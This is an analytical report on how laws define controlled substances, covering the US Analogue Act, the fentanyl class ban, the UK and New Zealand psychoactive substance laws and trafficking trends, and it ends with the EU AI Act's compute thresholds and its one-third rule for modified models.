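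### What a label can and cannot do

Sellers rely on labels to keep their products outside the Act's human consumption condition. *Statement of Joseph T. Rannazzisi* (2013), the DEA's testimony to a Senate hearing, described petrol stations and convenience stores openly selling drugs as incense, plant food, jewellery cleaner and snail repellent, often marked "not for human consumption" or "for novelty use only".

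A label of this kind has never been a complete defence, and Congress made that explicit in 2018. Under the U.S. Code's *Treatment of controlled substance analogues*, evidence that nobody marketed a substance for human consumption is not enough "by itself" to show that nobody intended people to consume it. The amendment also lists factors that a court may consider:

- how the seller marketed, advertised and labelled the substance;
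- whether the substance is known to work for the purpose on the label;
- how its price compares with the normal price of the product it claims to be;
- whether anyone diverted it from legitimate channels, or made, imported or distributed it secretly;
- whether the defendant knew or should have known that people would consume it;
- whether someone made or sold it in order to avoid the drug laws.

Zencense's potpourri would have done badly on this list because it sold for more than 90 times the usual price. It would also have failed on usefulness, because synthetic cannabinoids have no scent and, as Rannazzisi pointed out, add nothing to incense.

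"Research use only" is a harder label to discredit. Laboratories do buy obscure compounds in tiny quantities at high prices, so neither the price nor the stated purpose is necessarily suspicious. A prosecutor has to show who the customers were and what the seller knew about them. Useful evidence might be that the seller never asked which laboratory an order was for, or that staff answered questions about doses. The label does not make the sale lawful, but prosecution takes more work because investigators have to gather this evidence separately for each business.

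### Products outside the Act

Some products escape the Act without such a label because they do not meet its definition of an analogue, which must resemble a drug in Schedule I or II. Common benzodiazepines, sedatives such as diazepam and alprazolam, are in Schedule IV, so resembling them does not make an unlisted drug an analogue. UNODC's *Current NPS Threats* (2024) reported that new benzodiazepines, particularly bromazolam, kept appearing in tests on impaired drivers, hospital patients and people who had died. This gap narrows whenever the DEA puts a new benzodiazepine in Schedule I, as it did temporarily with several in 2023, because prosecutors can then compare later drugs with it.

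The requirement of a similar effect excludes other drugs. The US Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that some synthetic drugs may not qualify because their effects are unpredictable or combine those of more than one class of drug. A seller could therefore benefit from replacing a drug with one whose effects are less predictable or more mixed. Drugs outside the definition are not necessarily safer. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has reported a rise in overdose deaths from fentanyl mixed with the veterinary tranquilizers xylazine and medetomidine. Neither is structurally similar to fentanyl, and the medicine that reverses an opioid overdose does not work on them.

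Peptides are short chains of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. The best known are weight-loss drugs such as semaglutide, and websites sell unapproved versions of them in vials marked "research use only". Designer drugs carry similar labels, but the Analogue Act does not apply to these peptides. Semaglutide does not resemble any drug in Schedule I or II, and people do not take it as a stimulant, a depressant or a hallucinogen, so even the clearest proof that customers inject it would not make it an analogue.

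The Analogue Act does not cover these peptides, but selling them for human use can still be illegal under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. That law treats a product as a drug if it is intended to treat a disease or to affect the body's structure or functions, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not have to compare molecules. In December 2024 the FDA sent warning letters to several online sellers of weight-loss peptides, arguing that their own marketing showed that the products were for people, despite what was written on the labels. In a warning letter, the FDA demands a correction and threatens further action but does not impose a penalty. If the trade continues despite these letters, the reason is weak enforcement rather than a missing definition.

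### The cost of proving similarity

Even when a product plausibly meets the definition, prosecutors have to prove that it does. For GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), auditors interviewed federal prosecutors and drug task forces about cases involving unlisted drugs related to fentanyl. Most of the officials who discussed the Act said they needed expert witnesses on both structure and effect, whom the defence could answer with its own experts. They called the result a "battle of the experts" and said that prosecutors could spend a lot of time and money with little certainty about the verdict. Effect is no easier to prove than structure, because ethical rules prevent researchers from testing such drugs on people and the experts have to extrapolate.

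The U.S. Department of Justice (2021) called these prosecutions "cumbersome and resource intensive" and complained that the Act "is not a regulatory tool". It was asking Congress to ban all close relatives of fentanyl as a class, so it had a reason to emphasise the Act's weaknesses. In the same statement, however, it said that prosecutors had achieved "excellent results" with the Act when they needed it. Public defenders told GAO that a class ban was unnecessary, in part because harmful analogues were already illegal.

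People who had no stake in that debate provide better evidence of the burden. McAvoy (2017), a federal judge in New York, wrote to the US Sentencing Commission about a case involving methylone, a synthetic stimulant. The defence had produced an expert's report, the government had responded, and the judge had then commissioned a third opinion from an independent chemist. Methylone was already in Schedule I, so nobody had to prove that it was an analogue. But the federal sentencing guidelines did not mention it, so the judge had to decide which listed drug it most resembled to convert its weight into an equivalent weight of marijuana.

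Courts making these comparisons reached very different answers. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Public Data Presentation for Synthetic Cathinones, Synthetic Cannabinoids, and Fentanyl* (2018) covers 117 people sentenced in fiscal year 2015 over methylone or two closely related drugs. Courts counted a gram of the drug as 250 grams of marijuana in 51 cases, 500 grams in 49, and either 200 or 380 grams in the other 17. The marijuana quantity affects the recommended sentence, so two people caught with the same amount of methylone could face different recommendations because their judges had compared it with different drugs. Listing a compound settles whether it is illegal, but disputes about what it resembles can return under any later rule that depends on similarity.

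### Waiting for a schedule

A prosecutor can avoid the question of similarity by waiting until the government lists the compound. The quickest administrative route is a temporary order, which the DEA can issue to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. The agency must give 30 days' notice and consider the history and current pattern of abuse, its extent and seriousness, and the risk to public health. The order lasts for up to two years, with a possible third while permanent proceedings continue.

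DEA officials told GAO that a temporary order for one new relative of fentanyl typically took over a year. Part of the difficulty is evidence, since a new drug may be linked to few overdose deaths and laboratories may not yet know how to detect it. Between May 2016 and February 2018 the DEA listed 16 new relatives of fentanyl, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, but it sometimes encountered another within weeks of announcing a listing. If a typical new drug is on a national market for less than two years, an order that takes more than one will often arrive when sellers are already preparing to switch to another drug.

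Permanent listing takes more work. The Department of Health and Human Services must evaluate eight factors, including the drug's effects and its potential for dependence, and the DEA cannot list a drug if the department recommends against it. Opponents can also contest a proposal at a formal hearing. In November 2024 an administrative judge held such a hearing on DOI and DOC, two hallucinogens that some websites sell as "research chemicals". The transcript of a single day, DEA (2024), is 311 pages long.

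The DEA sought to list DOI and DOC in Schedule I by name, although both seem to be good candidates for prosecution under the Analogue Act. Each differs by only one atom from DOB, a hallucinogen already in Schedule I. The DEA's choice is understandable, since one conviction would not have settled either drug's status. But listing DOI makes research harder. Neuroscientists use it to study serotonin receptors in animals, and the Analogue Act doesn't apply to them because they do not intend anyone to consume it. Once a drug is in Schedule I, a laboratory needs a special registration to possess it.

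Waiting has another drawback because a listing applies only to later conduct. For sales made before the listing, prosecutors must still prove similarity, as they had to with XLR-11. Brisson (2020), in *Ending the Creation of “Legal” Synthetic Drugs*, points out that chemists watch closely for new listings. If prosecutors usually wait, a seller who stops on the day of the listing can expect to keep the earlier profits.

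### Cases that nobody brings

Sentencing statistics do not separate Analogue Act cases from other drug cases, so they give only a rough sense of scale. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, federal courts sentenced 191 people in fiscal year 2015 for trafficking mainly in synthetic cathinones and 138 for trafficking mainly in synthetic cannabinoids. Many of these cases probably involved drugs that were already scheduled. Methylone and MDPV, for instance, had been in Schedule I since 2011.

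Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* shows 348 people sentenced for trafficking in "fentanyl analogues" in fiscal year 2024, up from 126 in 2019. The 2024 figure was 1.9% of all federal drug trafficking cases. However, the sentencing guidelines use that term for a chemical relative of fentanyl whether or not a schedule lists it. The most common one in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Fentanyl Analogue Trafficking* is para-fluorofentanyl, with 125 cases, and Schedule I has listed that compound for decades. The number of convictions that depended on the Analogue Act must therefore be much smaller than 348.

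Federal prosecutors did pursue open retail sales. Half of the 138 traffickers in the cannabinoid cases worked in shops, including 40 who owned one. But that is only 69 shop workers nationwide in a year, while forensic laboratories filed more than 41,200 reports of synthetic cannabinoids in 2012, according to Rannazzisi. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different years, one seller can generate many reports, and states also bring cases under their own laws. Still, a shopkeeper who looked only at the federal figures would have had little reason to expect prosecution.

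The cost of proving similarity cannot fully explain why enforcement is rare. In February 2018 the DEA temporarily banned fentanyl's close relatives as a class, so prosecutors no longer had to prove that each one was similar to fentanyl. GAO found that they had used the new rule in only eight cases by December 2020. One reason may be that fewer of these drugs were in circulation by then. Another is how investigators work. DEA field offices and task forces told GAO that they generally target trafficking organisations rather than particular drugs. They often seize mixtures and learn what is in them only when a laboratory reports back, and laboratories do not analyse about 30% of the samples they receive.

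The mixtures also let prosecutors ignore an unlisted drug. If a bag contains heroin and an unfamiliar opioid, they can charge only the heroin and avoid arguing about the opioid's chemistry. The U.S. Department of Justice found that only three of the eight cases involved enough of a newly banned drug to trigger a mandatory minimum sentence. In two of those three, nearly every defendant also faced charges over other drugs that would have triggered one anyway. Charging the listed drug is a sensible use of resources against ordinary dealers, who rarely sell only unlisted drugs, but prosecutors can't do this with a website that sells nothing else.

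### When a gap is worth leaving open

Closing every gap would also have drawbacks. According to GAO, one benefit of letting the class ban on fentanyl's relatives expire would be a lower risk of putting drugs with medical uses or little potential for abuse in Schedule I. Such mistakes are hard to reverse, because the government would have to evaluate the drug again before removing it, and Schedule I status makes the necessary research harder. Some researchers told GAO this was a "catch-22". Officials at the National Institutes of Health said that getting every approval could take more than a year. However, the DEA had approved all 28 researchers who applied to study fentanyl's relatives, and the median federal review took about two months. The approval process is probably hardest for small institutions with no staff to handle the paperwork.

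The Federal Defender Sentencing Guidelines Committee's *Public Comment on Synthetic Cathinones, Tetrahydrocannabinol (THC), and Synthetic Cannabinoids* (2017) argued that too little was known about these "understudied substances" to write just sentencing rules, whether for single compounds or for whole classes. A Schedule I penalty would be disproportionate for a drug that turns out to be mild. And if sellers replace each banned drug with a new one, banning a mild drug may move its users to one that nobody has studied.

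The weakness in this argument is that an understudied drug is not necessarily mild. The Congressional Research Service (2016) concluded that the effects of many synthetic drugs were unknown, and users may be the first to discover them. Rannazzisi recalled a chemist who tried to make a legal substitute for the painkiller meperidine and produced a contaminated batch that gave users symptoms of advanced Parkinson's disease. The semi-synthetic cannabinoids sold in Europe carry a similar, if less dramatic, risk. EUDA reports that batches vary widely in strength and may contain drugs not listed on the packet.

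Much of that danger comes from careless manufacture rather than the intended drug. Governments could reduce it by requiring accurate labels, limiting doses and keeping the products away from children, without treating every seller as a trafficker. Restraint in enforcement is therefore easiest to defend where legislators have deliberately left a mild drug out of the criminal law and regulate it in another way.

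A grey market is harder to defend where a drug is probably illegal and officials do nothing. Customers may take open sale as a sign that a product is legal or even safe, and EUDA warns that the apparent legality of semi-synthetic cannabinoids may attract people who have never used cannabis. Cautious companies stay out, leaving the market to those that worry less about the law and probably less about quality. A prosecutor can also single out one seller, years later, for doing what hundreds of others did openly.

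## Drug bans by chemical class and by effect

When similarity is judged case by case, nobody can be sure of a new compound's legal status until a jury has decided. Legislators have tried to fix this in two ways. One is class-wide control, which specifies in advance the chemical structures that are covered. The other is a ban by effect, which covers any substance that acts on the mind, whatever its structure. The United States chose class-wide control for fentanyl-related substances, and the United Kingdom uses both methods.

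### How the fentanyl class works

For years, the DEA listed fentanyl's relatives one by one. In February 2018, its *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2018) put all "fentanyl-related substances" in Schedule I as a class. The class includes any compound that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of change and is not already listed in any schedule. One of the five, in general terms, is replacing a particular ring of atoms with any other single ring.

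A chemist can check a compound against this description without knowing its effects, and no jury has to decide how much similarity is "substantial". Unlike the Analogue Act, the ban applies even to substances not intended for human consumption, so it covers samples in university laboratories as well as drugs sold on the street. The order took effect the day the DEA published it, about five weeks after a notice of intent.

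The words "one or more" make the class very large, because the changes can be combined. In a simplified example, a chemist could leave each of a molecule's five sites unchanged or make one of four changes to it, which would allow 5^5 − 1 = 3,124 new compounds. At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2021), a White House drug policy official cited customs data suggesting that relatively simple changes to fentanyl could produce as many as 4,800 compounds.

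The ban applies to every compound that fits the description, including those that nobody has made and those that the DEA has not named. When the DEA identifies a member of the class, it publishes the name, as it did for five compounds in *Chemical Names of Previously Controlled Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2019). Sellers therefore have an official but incomplete list of what the government thinks the rule covers, which they lack under the Analogue Act.

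Congress extended the temporary order ten times. The *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (HALT Fentanyl Act), signed on 16 July 2025, made the class permanent, defined by the same five changes to fentanyl's structure.

### Members of the class that do not act like fentanyl

The DEA assumed that compounds with structures like fentanyl's would act like fentanyl, though it already knew of exceptions. In 1985 it had temporarily banned two relatives, benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl, but it lifted the ban a year later because further evaluation found no evidence that people would abuse them. According to GAO, the agency worded the 2018 description to exclude both. Drafters can make such exceptions only for compounds that someone has already tested.

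The early test results supported the DEA. By March 2021 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had analysed 15 members of the class and found that all activated opioid receptors and had a high potential for abuse. Later results were less uniform. Douglas Throckmorton of the FDA told the House hearing in December 2021 that his agency had studied somewhat more than 25 members. One appeared to block the main opioid receptor, as the overdose antidote naloxone does, and at least one other seemed to have effects other than activating that receptor. He said the blocker might be worth studying, but did not claim it would work as a medicine.

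These results do not show what share of the class is harmless. The 15 compounds that HHS analysed first had all turned up in forensic laboratories, so traffickers had probably chosen them because they worked. A random sample of the 4,800 would probably include more inactive compounds. GAO also counted 31 relatives of fentanyl that fit the class description but that the DEA had listed individually. Five of them are in Schedule II because they have a medical use, including remifentanil, which doctors use for pain relief during surgery. These 31 are not representative either, since drug companies had looked for useful compounds and paid to test them.

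The FDA's findings also affected who could make the ban permanent. To do so by regulation, the DEA needed a scientific evaluation and a recommendation from HHS, which it requested for the whole class in February 2020. According to *The Overdose Crisis* (Throckmorton, 2021), the FDA concluded that it could not make such a finding because the class was vast, there were data on fewer than 30 members, and some of those tested did not activate the receptor. Congress could still make the ban permanent because it can list drugs without an evaluation.

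HHS officials told GAO that the definition would make fewer mistakes if it also required an opioid effect. DEA officials replied that nobody would then know whether a new compound was covered until it had been tested. Both agencies were right. A 2012 US law on synthetic cannabinoids had already combined the two kinds of test, covering compounds that belonged to one of five structural families and were active at the cannabinoid receptor. A similar rule for fentanyl would have excluded the compound that resembles naloxone. Prosecutors would again have had to prove an effect, but activity at one named receptor is easier to establish in a laboratory than an effect "substantially similar" to another drug's.

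### What Congress did for researchers

The Biden administration proposed a quick way out of Schedule I for less dangerous members of the class. HHS would have assessed a compound mainly by its effect on the opioid receptor and considered three other factors where evidence existed, rather than weighing the usual eight. If HHS found that the compound had less potential for abuse than drugs in the least restrictive schedule, the Justice Department would have had 90 days to remove it from control. A compound with more potential for abuse than that, but less than drugs in Schedules I and II, would have moved to Schedule III.

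Congress did not adopt an expedited route for removing harmless compounds from the schedule. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) notes that such a compound has to go through the ordinary process or wait for new legislation. The DEA finds some reassurance in the case of naloxone, which the government removed from Schedule II in 1974. But naloxone was a single drug with an obvious use, whereas a company would have to invest in an untested member of the fentanyl class before it could show that the compound should be removed.

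Congress did make it easier to do research on fentanyl's relatives and other drugs. A scientist already registered to study a Schedule I or II drug can start work on another Schedule I drug 30 days after notifying the government. If an applicant has no such registration, the government has 45 days to grant one or begin proceedings to refuse it. Colleagues at the same institution can share a registration under certain conditions, and one registration can cover several sites in the same city or county. A registered scientist whose compound has just been added to Schedule I can continue working on it while an application is pending.

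The faster registration covers only research that one of three federal departments conducts or funds, or that the FDA has cleared as an investigation of a new drug. A privately funded chemist screening compounds long before any human trial will often not qualify. These reforms make it easier to discover that a member of the class is harmless, but they don't make it easier to have that compound removed from the ban.

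### Whether class bans caused the shift to nitazenes

The DEA expected a class ban to discourage traffickers from redesigning fentanyl, and GAO's figures at first seem to show that it did. Law enforcement reports of fentanyl relatives that no schedule listed by name fell from 7,058 in 2016–2017 to 787 in 2018–2019, a drop of 89%.

Most of that drop seems to come from reclassification. The DEA had listed 11 of these drugs individually shortly before the class order, and GAO left 5,065 later reports of them out of the second figure. Adding those reports back gives 5,852, only 17% below the earlier total. Many of them may concern old stock, so the DEA could still be right in its narrower claim that traffickers lost interest in inventing new related drugs. GAO did not try to determine why reports fell.

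Some American traffickers may have returned to fentanyl itself. GAO cites federal health data showing that deaths involving fentanyl rose in 2018 while deaths involving its chemical relatives fell. Such a return would make sense, because a trafficker has little reason to prefer an unfamiliar relative that is just as illegal.

China introduced its own class ban on fentanyl's relatives in May 2019. US customs officers made 352 seizures of fentanyl and its relatives from China in fiscal year 2018, but only 10 in the first ten months of fiscal year 2020. Over the same period, seizures from Mexico rose from 220 to 669. The customs records combine fentanyl with its relatives, so they show that the route changed but not whether traffickers changed the drug.

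Nitazenes are harder to control by class because their core differs from fentanyl's, so no list of changes to fentanyl will cover them. The timing of their spread fits the theory that the bans encouraged them, since isotonitazene spread from around 2019, the year after the American order and the year of the Chinese one. Brorphine, which belongs to another opioid family, the orphines, appeared in Europe at about the same time. Colombo Plan's *Emerging Global Synthetic Opioid Threats* (2026), an alert from an intergovernmental organisation based in Sri Lanka, describes brorphine as a replacement for fentanyl's relatives or an additive to other opioids, and says it probably came from clandestine laboratories in China.

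Timing alone is weak evidence, however. Sellers could have found the nitazenes in old chemical literature without any new ban. Once laboratories know about a drug, they look for it more often, so it seems to spread faster. The Taliban's 2022 ban on growing opium poppies came too late to explain the first nitazenes, but it may have helped later ones spread by threatening the heroin supply. Nitazenes also have not simply displaced fentanyl in the United States. The DEA warned in 2026 that dealers were increasingly mixing fentanyl with nitazenes and with cychlorphine, another orphine, The Center Square reported.

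The evidence of substitution is better among the nitazenes themselves, where sellers repeatedly switched drugs as existing ones were controlled. *China clamps down on nitazene-related substances* (Wang, 2025) reports that China listed 46 substances, including certain nitazenes, in July 2024. A year later, China banned the whole family by a generic definition. Shan Yehua, a senior Chinese drug control official, explained that the authorities had found new substitutes for the substances they had just listed (Wang, 2025, *China to regulate all nitazene-related substances*). The claim that banning named drugs pushes sellers towards closely related ones is therefore well supported. It is plausible but unproven that the fentanyl class bans created the nitazene trade.

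The UK followed the same course as China. It banned 14 nitazenes by name in March 2024 and added a generic definition on 15 January 2025, according to the UK government's *Government response to the ACMD's sixth addendum advice on nitazenes*. While the definition was still a proposal, the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD), the expert body that advises British ministers, recommended widening it to include further variants that might appear. It also wanted the government to consult universities and the chemical and pharmaceutical industries first, which was sensible because a generic definition may cover compounds with legitimate uses. The council sent the government further advice on the definition in October 2025. Even a well-drafted definition needs updating, and one written for nitazenes does not cover orphines.

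### The UK ban on psychoactive effects

A rule based on effect could cover fentanyl, nitazenes and orphines together. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2019 US bill that would have added drugs that activate the main opioid receptor to Schedule I as a group. Such a rule would also cover some harmless drugs. Loperamide, a diarrhoea medicine, activates that receptor, but at normal doses hardly any of it reaches the brain. Congress would have had to exempt medicines like this.

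The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 goes much further, covering any substance "capable of producing a psychoactive effect in a person who consumes it", unless the act exempts it. A substance has such an effect if it alters a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. The act does not require a comparison with a listed drug or set a minimum strength.

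Taken literally, that definition includes coffee, wine and cigarettes. The act therefore exempts caffeine, alcohol, nicotine and tobacco products, along with food and medicines. It also exempts drugs that the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 already controls, so that two sets of penalties do not overlap. Healthcare and approved scientific research have separate exemptions. The ban's scope depends heavily on the exemptions, since they cover most of what people consume for its effect on their mood.

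The act makes it a crime to produce, supply, import or export a psychoactive substance for people to consume for its effects, with a maximum sentence of seven years. Possession for personal use is not an offence except in prisons and other places of detention. A supplier is guilty only if he knew or suspected that the substance was psychoactive, or should have, and also knew that someone was likely to take it for that effect or was reckless about whether anyone would. This test is easier to apply than the knowledge requirement in *McFadden*, because a shopkeeper can know that a product makes customers high without knowing any chemistry.

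Nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, is an anaesthetic as well as a party drug, and defendants soon argued that it was therefore an exempt medicine. In *R v Chapman* (2017), the Court of Appeal rejected this argument for canisters sold for recreational use. The same gas could be a medicine in a hospital and a banned substance at a festival, depending on how it was presented and supplied. A rule based purely on effect could not draw that distinction, so the court also had to consider purpose.

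Alkyl nitrites, or poppers, cause a brief rush by widening blood vessels. In March 2016 the ACMD advised that this was not a psychoactive effect under the act because the drugs do not act directly on the brain, and the government accepted the advice. But the act does not contain the word "directly", and in *R v Rochester* (2018), another nitrous oxide case, the Court of Appeal held that an indirect effect is enough. The ruling removed the main reason for thinking poppers were legal, although neither their chemistry nor the wording of the act had changed. Parliament could have avoided the problem by exempting poppers by name.

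Prosecutors must also prove that a substance is psychoactive. This is simple for a well-known drug but harder for a new one, as it is under the Analogue Act. The Home Office, which is responsible for the act, arranged for laboratories to test whether new substances act on receptors in cells. An expert then has to infer from the results how the substance affects a person. Prosecutors therefore still depend on experts, even though they do not have to show that the substance resembles another drug.

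### What happened after the UK ban

The Home Office's 2018 review of the act found that open sale had largely ended, with more than 300 shops closing or no longer selling the drugs. This is the clearest success of the effect rule. Shops could not switch to a new compound, because any replacement that customers wanted to buy would also be psychoactive.

The share of people aged 16 to 24 in England and Wales who had taken a new psychoactive substance in the past year also fell, from 2.6% in 2015/16 to 1.2% in 2016/17, according to the national crime survey. The review found no similar fall among children, and use remained a serious problem among homeless people and prisoners. The crime survey samples households, so it largely misses both groups and probably understates how much use continued. Supply moved from shops to street dealers.

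The ban very probably closed the shops, but the evidence that it reduced harm is much weaker. Registered deaths involving these drugs in England and Wales fell from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017, then rose to 125 in 2018, according to official figures published after the review. The review also compared only the periods before and after the ban, without comparing them to a similar country that had kept the old law. In December 2016 the government had separately put many more synthetic cannabinoids under the 1971 act, which may account for part of any change.

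### New Zealand's approval scheme

New Zealand also defined the products it controlled by their effect on the mind, but it intended to let some stay on sale. Under its Psychoactive Substances Act 2013, a manufacturer could get a product approved by showing that it posed no more than a low risk of harm. This put the burden of proof on manufacturers, who knew most about the product and expected to profit from it. It also gave them a reason to keep selling a low-risk compound instead of constantly inventing new ones.

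While officials prepared the full testing rules, the act allowed some existing products to stay on sale under interim approvals. The number of shops selling them fell from several thousand to fewer than 200. Customers and protests then concentrated around the remaining shops, and reports of addiction and other harm continued. The interim products were the only part of the scheme that the public saw, but they were a poor trial of it because they had not passed the full safety tests.

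In May 2014, an election year, Parliament cancelled every interim approval. In response to campaigners against animal testing, it also barred the regulator from using animal trial results as evidence that a product was safe. Researchers normally test a new drug on animals before giving it to people, so manufacturers had no practical way to produce the evidence they needed. No product received full approval in the years that followed. The law still allowed approvals, but in practice it worked as a general ban much like the British one.

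The scheme stalled because of politics and its rules of evidence, not because officials could not define a psychoactive product. It therefore shows that approval by demonstrated safety depends on a test that applicants can take and on legislators who will tolerate some harm from approved products, but not that such approval is unworkable.

### The errors of each rule

Drafters make most of a class rule's errors when they write it, because they decide which chemical changes to include before anyone has tested most of the resulting compounds. Wrongly including a compound mainly harms researchers and future patients, who may never learn what they have missed. A compound with a new core, however dangerous, is legal under the rule until someone amends the rule. But a manufacturer can usually find out in advance whether the rule covers a compound.

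Errors under an effect rule arise later, when somebody has to apply it to a particular substance. Britain's effect rule covered nitazenes from the first sale, before any official had written a description of them. The scope of the exemptions and the meaning of "effect" are uncertain, as sellers of laughing gas and poppers discovered. The rule also treats a mild stimulant the same as a lethal opioid.

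That may be why the British government still banned the nitazenes by name and then as a class. Under the 1971 act they became Class A drugs, the most serious category. This made possession a crime and raised the maximum sentence for supply from seven years to life. The broad rule covers a new drug immediately but with lower penalties, and the class rule adds higher penalties once experts have identified a dangerous family of drugs.

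The HALT Fentanyl Act applies mandatory minimum sentences to large quantities of any compound in the class it bans, including those that nobody has tested. The Biden administration had proposed applying these minimums only where a drug had caused death or serious injury, and letting courts reduce a sentence if the compound later proved harmless. Civil rights groups told GAO that a defendant could otherwise go to prison over a substance with no harmful effect. The Analogue Act, by contrast, requires prosecutors to prove that a substance has, or was claimed to have, an effect similar to that of a controlled drug.

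## The EU AI Act and the one-third rule for modified models

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, also combines two kinds of test, but mostly to assign duties to companies rather than to ban models. A company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name is that model's provider. Its duties depend on the model's capability, which the Act assesses with a functional definition and a compute threshold. The Act does not settle who is responsible after a second company alters the model, so in 2025 the European Commission, which enforces these rules, set another compute test to decide this.

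### Capability as the definition, compute as the presumption

The lower of the Act's two tiers covers general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. But a model that can only transcribe speech is outside the tier even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model can be inside it with less than 10^23. Providers in this tier must document how they made the model, inform companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

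The upper tier covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Their providers must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Article 51 places a model in this tier if it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models".

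The AI Act compares a model with whichever models lead the field. Like the effect clause of the Analogue Act, this comparison sets only a lower limit, so a model better than all its rivals still counts. But the AI Act's limit rises as the field advances, whereas the Analogue Act compares a new drug with a list of scheduled drugs, so a drug remains an analogue even after somebody invents a stronger one.

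A developer cannot easily apply that comparison to a model that does not exist yet. Article 51 therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass this threshold, which can be before training begins. The guidelines accept estimates with a 30% margin of error, so a developer could honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that actually used slightly more than the threshold.

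The presumption of high-impact capabilities does not apply below 10^25 FLOP. A model that matched the most advanced models with less compute would still meet the definition in Article 3(64), but its provider would have no duty to notify anyone, so the Commission would have to discover the model's capabilities itself.

### Rebutting the presumption and designating a model

A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue, when it notifies the European Commission, that the model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk. The provider must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission has ruled out in advance the argument that safeguards have made a model safe, because it considers them part of how the provider manages risks that the model still poses. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, treated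 safeguards the same way.

Under Article 51, the Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The criteria are in Annex XIII. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives the number of users, scalability and access to tools as examples. The annex also lists the number of weights, the size and quality of the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, and benchmark results. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

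Annex XIII therefore mixes structural and functional features and adds a third kind, popularity, which has no counterpart in the drug definitions. Including popularity makes sense for an Act concerned with large-scale harm, since a flaw in a widely used model affects more people. However, the annex does not weight the criteria, so a developer below the threshold cannot calculate whether the Commission will designate its model. The developer will at least know when its new duties apply, because they start only when the Commission informs it of the decision.

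As of early December 2026, the Commission appears not to have officially announced any designation under Annex XIII or any successful rebuttal. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, according to the text on the law firm Hannes Snellman's website. A rebuttal could succeed without the public knowing, because the Commission keeps providers' submissions confidential. The Commission has been able to impose fines only since 2 August 2026, and it made its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

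Rebuttals may become more important because the threshold has not changed. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to use its power to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. A new model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP might be well behind the leading models of late 2026, which would give its developer a plausible case for rebuttal.

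Whether that case should succeed depends on how one reads "most advanced". The Commission's guidelines state that the phrase does not refer to a fixed level of capability. Hacker, a law professor, and Holweg, a professor of operations management, argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* for a fairly stable level. They point out that if the level moves, GPT-4 could have left the upper tier when OpenAI released GPT-4o, even though GPT-4 had become no safer. They also think a moving level is incompatible with a fixed compute threshold.

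Their first argument is better. The second is weak because the Act lets the Commission adjust the threshold as technology improves, and the ordinary meaning of "most advanced" favours the Commission. The guidelines also limit the problem, because the test is whether a model was among the most advanced when its provider notified the Commission. They describe later reassessment only for models that the Commission has designated, so it is not clear that a model that enters the tier by notification leaves it when a better one appears. The moving standard mainly helps newcomers, whose models may be as dangerous as an older model that remains in the tier.

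### The one-third rule

A recital in the Act's preamble notes that companies may modify or fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models". But as Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the Act does not specify what sort of change creates a new model or who then has to comply. This matters far more for models than for drugs. Selling a banned compound is an offence no matter who made it, but most duties in this part of the AI Act fall on a model's provider, so it must be clear who that is.

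The European Commission decided that a company that alters someone else's model, which it calls a downstream modifier, becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than one third as much compute as training the original model.

Sometimes the modifier cannot know the original figure, because the first developer has not disclosed it, and cannot estimate it either. The guidelines then replace it with a general threshold, either the Act's 10^25 FLOP or the Commission's own 10^23:

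- if the original model has systemic risk, the line is one third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP;
- for any other general-purpose model, it is one third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

These fallback thresholds are usually stricter than the actual one. A model in the upper tier because of its compute took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, so one third of its actual training compute is higher than the fallback. A modifier near the fallback threshold therefore has a reason to find out how much compute the original developer used.

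The Commission chose a relative line because a given modification costs more on a larger model. By the rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D, further training on D′ tokens takes about 6 × N × D′ operations. The number of weights, N, is the same before and after, so it cancels out:

(6 × N × D′) / (6 × N × D) = D′ / D

For ordinary fine-tuning, then, the rule effectively depends on whether the modifier used more than a third as much data as the original developer, regardless of what the data contained.

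In the lower tier, a modifier that exceeds the one-third threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too. The modifier then has to notify the Commission and meet the upper tier's testing and risk-reduction duties.

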